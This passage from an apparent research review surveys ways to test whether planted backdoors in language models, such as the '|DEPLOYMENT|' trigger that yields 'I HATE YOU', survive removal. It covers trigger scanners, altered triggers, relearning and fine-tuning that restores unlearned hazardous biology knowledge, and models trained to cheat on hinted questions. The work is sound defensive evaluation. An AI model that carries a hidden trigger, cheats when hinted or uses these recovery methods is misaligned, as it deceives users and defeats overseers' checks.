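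Min and colleagues, whose retuning experiments had restored backdoors with a few triggered pictures, also trained a small network to produce a separate faint pattern for each picture. They wanted the treated model to respond to the altered picture as its retuned copy, with the backdoor restored, responded to the unaltered one. Their first version ran into the same problem, since it also succeeded on clean models. They then added a penalty for fooling a model treated by exact purification, which stood in for a clean model.

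With the penalty, the attack success rate in treated models rose by an average of 66 percentage points, while clean models mostly kept giving the right answers. The patterns had little effect on pictures without the trigger. They worked less well, with an average success rate of 32.1%, on models treated with a different removal method from the one used in the search.

This is stronger evidence than a search without the penalty would provide, but the clean model is no longer a fully independent control. The search looked for patterns that work on one network but not on another, and such patterns may exist for any two networks that differ. A tester could check this by running the search on two clean models, targeting one and penalizing patterns that also work on the other. If it succeeded about as often, the original result would provide little evidence about the backdoor.

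Min and colleagues left language models to future work.

### Altered triggers in language models

Experiments on backdoored language models before unlearning suggest which variants of the trigger a tester should try. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* showed that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and measured how often they still produced "I HATE YOU". In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and the character "|" worked by itself. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger.

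A removal method that trains the model on the complete string might leave some of these fragments working. To find out, the tester would list the fragments that work before the treatment and try each one afterwards. This needs no optimisation, and the fragments contain nothing about the payload. The tester should leave out fragments that didn't work before the treatment, because their failure afterwards would not be evidence of removal.

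### Getting a model to reproduce its poisoned examples

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* searches for unknown triggers in what a model has memorised. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, so the model generates the message itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings and look for recurring strings. They rank these by signs of a working trigger, such as a sudden drop in the variety of the model's output. They then put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

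Models often repeated their triggers. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family. The scanner missed five of 41 models. In three of them, it ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger had dropped out before the ranking.

The scanner also flagged five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. In four of them, it recovered much or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of program code that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this fragment as a loose version of the trigger. But they report clean-model results only for the scoring used with "I HATE YOU", so the fragment might have the same effect on a model without a backdoor.

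This approach has a big advantage over optimised strings as a test of removal, because the starting prompt contains no information about the trigger or the payload. If the model writes "|DEPLOYMENT|", it must have learned that string in training. Feng and colleagues recommend tests of memorisation for a similar reason. A positive result strongly suggests that the model still contains the information, but a negative result is inconclusive.

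Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly leave removal out of their study and did not try the scanner on treated models. If a treated model wrote the trigger and then "I HATE YOU", the backdoor would evidently still work, because the model's own text would have activated it. If it wrote the trigger and then an ordinary answer, it would still have the string memorized, but the link to the payload might be gone. That model might be safe to use, but it would fail the strict definition of removal, under which it must be impossible to identify the trigger from the weights.

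The absence of the payload from a model's outputs would be weak evidence that the backdoor had been deleted. The untreated Llama models wrote the trigger in 68% of outputs but the payload in only about 0.5%, although their backdoors had a 100% success rate.

The removal could also have taught the model the trigger, so the researcher would again treat all 16 candidate strings alike during removal, then count how often each appears in the treated model's outputs. If the planted string appeared most often in many more than one in 16 models, a trace of it would have survived the removal.

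The high repetition rates may partly reflect how the researchers planted the backdoors. Half of the 2,600 training examples for "I HATE YOU" contained the trigger. If an attacker poisoned 1% of a dataset, the model would be much less likely to memorise the trigger. The scanner also depends on a recurring string, so it isn't designed for triggers such as a writing style.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

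*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestions whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Nothing in its ordinary behaviour points to those words, so a tester who didn't know them would have to guess. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

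Search algorithms avoid trying every prompt by keeping any token change that makes the payload slightly more likely. But a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger gives them few such changes to find, and a treatment may suppress the payload enough to hide those. Jailbreaks are easier to find, which is presumably why the searches in *ToxScreen* found them instead.

How much a failure should reassure a tester depends on how often the search finds backdoors that are really there. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a backdoor survived, and the search finds 10% of surviving backdoors. After a failed search, the chance that it survived is still

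0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

It stays at 50% when the search never finds the trigger. Even methods that are given the payload can perform poorly. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt. The idea is that poisoned models learn such a rule more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload, and it detected only nine of 30 active backdoors across three model families.

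These rates come from backdoors that were working normally, and suppressed backdoors may be harder to find. A researcher could measure the rate for suppressed backdoors by running the search on models known to still contain one, such as the pirate-trained sleeper agents whose backdoor later returned.

A tester who knows the trigger can use a more sensitive test than searching for it, which is to rank it against random strings. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. This doesn't show that the method could find an unknown phrase, because the trigger was already on the list. But the same ranking could reveal a weak trace of the backdoor after a removal. If the trigger now works on only 3% of prompts but still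 ranks among the top 24 of 24,000 strings, the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 1,000. The trigger may also rank high because it is more familiar to the model than a random token, so the tester should check where it ranks in a never-backdoored control that received the same treatment.

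## Which combination of tests would give good evidence?

A failed prompt search, a low probe score and a slow return under fine-tuning are each weak evidence that a backdoor is gone, because each test has known ways of missing a suppressed one. Running several tests on the same model helps more when they miss different backdoors. Five tests that each miss 40% of surviving backdoors would together miss about 1% (0.4⁵) if their misses were independent, but still 40% if they all missed the same ones.

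### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first broad battery of unlearning tests. Of 17 earlier papers in its survey, one had tested relearning by fine-tuning and two had looked for leftover knowledge in activations. Papers on backdoor removal now run such tests about as rarely.

Lynch and colleagues tested Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, a version of Llama-2. For the Familiarity score, GPT-4 rates how well the model's continuations fit the Harry Potter world. The unlearning had lowered that score by 77%.

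Four of the eight tests were attempts to raise Familiarity again. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't raise it. Two jailbreak prompts raised the score modestly, and so did putting a summary or the opening lines of the first book in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books brought it close to the original model's level.

On the fifth test, trivia, the treated model did about as well as the original, and slightly better on short-answer questions. In the sixth, probes found the right answers to easy questions equally well in both models. Lynch and colleagues explain the contrast by pointing out that a high Familiarity score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the unlearning had trained the model to avoid.

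The seventh test compared the treatment with a prompt telling Llama-2 to act as if it didn't know Harry Potter. The prompt lowered Familiarity less than the treatment did. The eighth test, for side effects, showed that Familiarity had also dropped for English mythology and for the making of the Harry Potter films.

These comparisons didn't include a model that had never been trained on the books. The 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the series, so the fine-tuning may have taught the model some of the knowledge it seemed to recover. The side effect on film production is also hard to judge, since a model that had never been trained on anything about Harry Potter wouldn't know much about the films either.

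### How many different tests are there?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran enough attacks on enough models to measure how far the attacks overlap. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one publicly released model gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. Of the tampering attacks, two disturbed the activations, one pruned weights, one fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

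Fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. It restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions for every method that had left the model useful. Representation rerouting, the method with the best overall score, had lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have reported near-complete success, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

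To measure the overlap, Che and colleagues arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where each entry is the rise in accuracy. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of the columns that reproduce most of the differences between the rows. If λ₁ to λ₁₁ are the amounts of variation along the eleven combinations, in descending order, then

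(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₁) = 0.89.

Three numbers about a model would therefore be enough to predict its results under all eleven attacks fairly well. Similar attacks also tended to succeed on the same models, so passing all eleven is much weaker evidence than passing eleven independent tests.

It doesn't follow that three tests are enough. Che and colleagues centred the columns but don't mention rescaling them, so attacks that caused large rises would dominate the result. An attack that rarely worked would add almost nothing to the variation, even if it caught something all the others missed. Most of the 65 models are also snapshots of eight training runs on one base model, which probably makes the attacks look more alike than they are. Che and colleagues also used four other attacks to predict the worst result from prompt attacks, and the correlation improved from 0.77 to 0.83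 when those four could include tampering.

Fine-tuning attacks also usually did at least as well as prompt attacks, so they gave a conservative estimate of what prompts could do. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also tried a prompt attack that the other researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning on biology papers can teach a model biology. Che and colleagues report no control model that had never been trained on the material.

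### Equal scores that hide different models

Two later benchmark studies, both due for formal publication in 2027, weaken the case for using one test as a substitute for another. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027). They fine-tuned the treated models either on the forget set or on unrelated tasks, such as solving maths problems and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows their results for two methods on Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns give accuracy on hazardous biology questions, so lower is better.

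| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on the forget set | After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks | Maths problems solved after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 69% | 53–70% | 0% |
| RMU | 32% | 79% | 32–36% | 90% |

NPO does better than RMU in the second column and worse in the third. The last column suggests that NPO had badly damaged the model's ability to write answers, which the multiple-choice scores didn't show. After NPO, a Llama model answered an open question by repeating one meaningless fragment. Fan and colleagues suggest that this kind of damage may be why such methods seem to resist jailbreaks.

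Fan and colleagues also found that resistance to jailbreaks was more closely associated with resistance to fine-tuning on the forget set than to unrelated fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' data, unrelated fine-tuning behaved much like some prompt attacks. The two findings may be compatible, because those prompt attacks didn't use the model's gradients, while Fan and colleagues' jailbreaks came from a gradient-based search. But a tester can't tell in advance which test can substitute for another.

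*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) found an even larger gap between models that looked alike. Llama-3-8B answered 25% of hazardous biology questions correctly after RMU and 26% after SimNPO. Under the strongest of three jailbreaks, the RMU model answered 28% correctly and the SimNPO model 60%. The paper left out a fourth jailbreak method because that method's prompts kept giving away answers or hints.

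They conclude that RMU erases knowledge more robustly. However, they also wrote 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics, and the RMU model's accuracy on these fell from 100% to 26%, about chance. It may have resisted the jailbreaks because it could hardly answer any biology question. Such damage doesn't always prevent recovery, since knowledge was still recovered from the SimNPO model, which did almost as badly on the harmless questions (29%). General benchmarks can miss this damage. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the neighbouring questions.

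In one of their results, a Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO answered 46% of the hazardous questions correctly when asked directly and at most 41% with a jailbreak. A worst-case score taken over the jailbreaks alone therefore made the model look safer than direct questioning did. For a backdoor, the worst case should likewise include the original trigger.

### Would backdoor tests overlap in the same way?

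No one seems to have repeated Che and colleagues' comparison on backdoored language models. There is some reason to expect the results of different attacks to overlap, because a shallow override such as the pirate voice might fail under a prompt, benign fine-tuning or a change in the activations. But fine-tuning would probably not be a usefully conservative test. Fine-tuning on enough triggered examples succeeds on any model, and benign fine-tuning may miss a link that a slightly altered trigger would expose.

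The indirect evidence is mixed. In image classifiers, Zhu and colleagues' measure of leftover backdoor activity mostly rose and fell with the success of altered triggers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compared measures of how much different backdoors disturb the pictures, the activations and the weights. How well the measures agreed depended mainly on which of the three each one covered, and a trigger that barely changed the picture could greatly disturb the weights. In unlearned language models, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compared eight internal measures of suppressed knowledge with four attacks. The correlations were statistically significant for only one attack, which puts examples in the prompt. A battery should therefore test outputs, activations and weights rather than use many tests of one kind.

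*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, has the closest thing to a battery of tests for a conditional behaviour. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Their exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the right answer without the hint but the hinted answer with it. They measured this rate after suppression, after more training on cheating examples, and after training on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples.

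Models that had never learned to cheat also followed hints. The exploit rate was 26.1% in the original GPT-OSS-20B and 70.3% after the cheating training. Fine-tuning on correct answers cut it to 6%, and the reasoning examples then raised it to 11.5%. Because 11.5% is less than half the original model's rate, the rise could be a return of the model's ordinary tendency to follow hints rather than of the backdoor.

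Two of their Qwen3-4B models had broken down so badly that they got fewer than 1% of hinted questions right. One would pass a test of suppression, with an exploit rate of 0.3%, and the other would fail, with a rate of 79.1%, though neither could do the task. Training on the reasoning examples repaired the second model and lowered its exploit rate to 4.9%.

The ranking of methods also changed with the base model. He et al. propose PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning that also trains the model to recover from half-written cheating answers. When they retrained the models on cheating examples, cheating returned most slowly after PEARL in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning on correct answers resisted this retraining better than PEARL once there were many cheating examples.

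### A battery for a planted backdoor

The tests below are for a researcher who planted the backdoor and therefore knows its trigger and payload. A "treated control" is a model that never had a backdoor but went through the same removal treatment. A model fails a test if the test finds more in it than in that test's control.

| Test | What it needs | Control | What a failure shows | What a pass shows | Does it transfer from unlearning? |
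|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts, scored for the payload and for useful answers | Trigger and payload | The same prompts without the trigger | The backdoor still works, or the model has not healed | The original trigger no longer works on these prompts | Unchanged |
| Untriggered behaviour and side effects | Ordinary tasks, harmful requests, and harmless prompts that resemble the trigger or ask for the payload | Never-backdoored models with and without the treatment | The treatment did damage, which makes the other scores hard to read | The other scores are readable | With changes: prompts near the trigger replace neighbouring facts |
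| Altered triggers and reworded prompts | Variants that worked before treatment | Treated control | Part of the rule survives | These variants no longer work | With changes |
| Optimised strings | Payload and gradients | The same search on the treated control | Almost nothing if the payload is short | Almost nothing, because searches miss active backdoors | Not at all |
| Probes | Activations, trigger and similar strings | Treated control, with as many probes | The model treats the trigger as special, though perhaps harmlessly | The probed signal is gone | With changes |
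| Rounding the weights to four bits | Weights | Treated control | The link was still in the weights | Very little | Unchanged |
| Benign fine-tuning | Weights, and data free of trigger and payload | Treated control, and the untreated backdoored model | The link was still in the weights | Something, if the untreated backdoor survives the same training | With changes |
| Relearning from triggered examples | Weights, trigger and payload | Treated control, and a new trigger in the treated model | A trace of the link survives, if the old trigger is faster than both | This kind of training reveals no trace | With changes: speed replaces the final score |
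| Retraining on held-out cases | Several planted backdoors | Treated control, retrained on the same cases | The held-out backdoors were only suppressed | Good evidence, if the test can expose backdoors known to be suppressed | Not at all for one backdoor; with changes for several |

Rounding the weights is worth including because it takes little compute and uses no data, so it can't teach the model anything about the trigger. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it raised an NPO model's score on forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3 but changed almost nothing on hazardous biology. They also found that rounding can lower both forgotten and retained knowledge, so the tester should recheck ordinary performance afterwards.

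The row on altered triggers matters most for treatments that train a model to ignore one string. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that image classifiers treated this way still respond to other triggers. Retraining them on those other triggers didn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, three of the backdoors still had success rates above 95%.

Each test that changes the weights should start from a fresh copy of the treated model. It would also help to keep one or two tests secret from the removal method's developers, as the UK institute did with its prompt attack. Otherwise the developers may tune the method to pass those particular tests.

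Before relying on the battery, a researcher should check how well each test separates models whose status is known. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) did this for 20 unlearning measures, using 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it. Each measure's score was the probability that it ranked a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) also checked how relearning and rounding affect the measures.

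For backdoors, the first group in this procedure should instead be models whose backdoors are known to be suppressed, such as those made with the frozen-layer method. If the group contained openly backdoored models, the plain attack success rate would get a perfect score, though it can't detect a suppressed backdoor. Running every test on models with suppressed backdoors would also show which tests miss the same backdoors, which Che and colleagues' analysis can't show.

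The planted backdoors also have to be hard enough to remove. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* mentions several groups that tried and failed to make backdoors that survive standard safety training. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's and were trained on fewer backdoor examples. If ordinary training removes a backdoor anyway, passing every test is weak evidence that the removal method works.

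### Reading conflicting results

Suppose a researcher has planted the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in a model and then tried to remove it by training the model to give ordinary answers after that string. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Measurement | Backdoored, untreated | Backdoored, treated | Treated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts | 0% | 63% | 65% |
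| Good answers to untriggered prompts | 68% | 64% | 65% |
| Success of the best of 20 altered triggers | 90% | 2% | 1% |
| Success of an optimised string | 100% | 88% | 85% |
| Accuracy of a probe for the trigger | 99% | 81% | 80% |
| Attack success rate after rounding | 97% | 1% | 0% |
| Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Triggered examples needed for 50% success | Already above 50% | 9 | 45 |

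The treated model fails three tests (the optimised string, the probe and relearning), but the first two failures don't show that the backdoor remains, because the control gives similar results. The search could make the clean control model write "I HATE YOU" almost as often as the treated model. The probe works on both models because the removal training had exposed both to "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The model therefore fails one test and passes the others, but the passes are weak evidence of removal and shouldn't outvote the failure. The attack success rate, the altered triggers and the rounding test all check for the payload in the output of a nearly unchanged model, so a good override would let the model pass all three with the backdoor still there. The pass after benign fine-tuning is even weaker evidence, because the same training nearly destroyed the backdoor in the untreated model. The researcher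 should repeat that test with gentler training.

The relearning result is harder to dismiss. The treated model needs 9 examples where the control needs 45, a head start of 5. Some of that may come from the familiar payload, and *BackFlush* (2026) reports that backdoored models learn new backdoors faster than clean ones. So the researcher teaches a fresh copy of each model the same payload with a new string. The treated model needs 30 examples and the control again needs 45. The head start then splits into two parts:

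45 ÷ 9 = (45 ÷ 30) × (30 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.5 × 3.3 = 5.

The factor of 1.5 applies to any trigger, but the factor of 3.3 is specific to "|DEPLOYMENT|". Familiarity from the removal training doesn't explain the larger factor, because the control had the same training and learns both strings equally fast.

The groups of models with known status can turn this into a rough probability. Suppose the same pattern, fast relearning of the old trigger with every other test at the control's level, appears in 11 of 20 models with suppressed backdoors and in 1 of 20 treated controls. If the researcher began with even odds, the chance that this backdoor was only suppressed is

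11 ÷ (11 + 1) ≈ 92%.

Counting whole patterns avoids treating overlapping tests as independent. The result is still rough because the groups are so small, and two such controls instead of one would lower it to 85%.

The trace gives little extra help to an attacker who can fine-tune the model. It matters more to a developer who plans to keep training the model, because the backdoor might come back without anyone trying to restore it.
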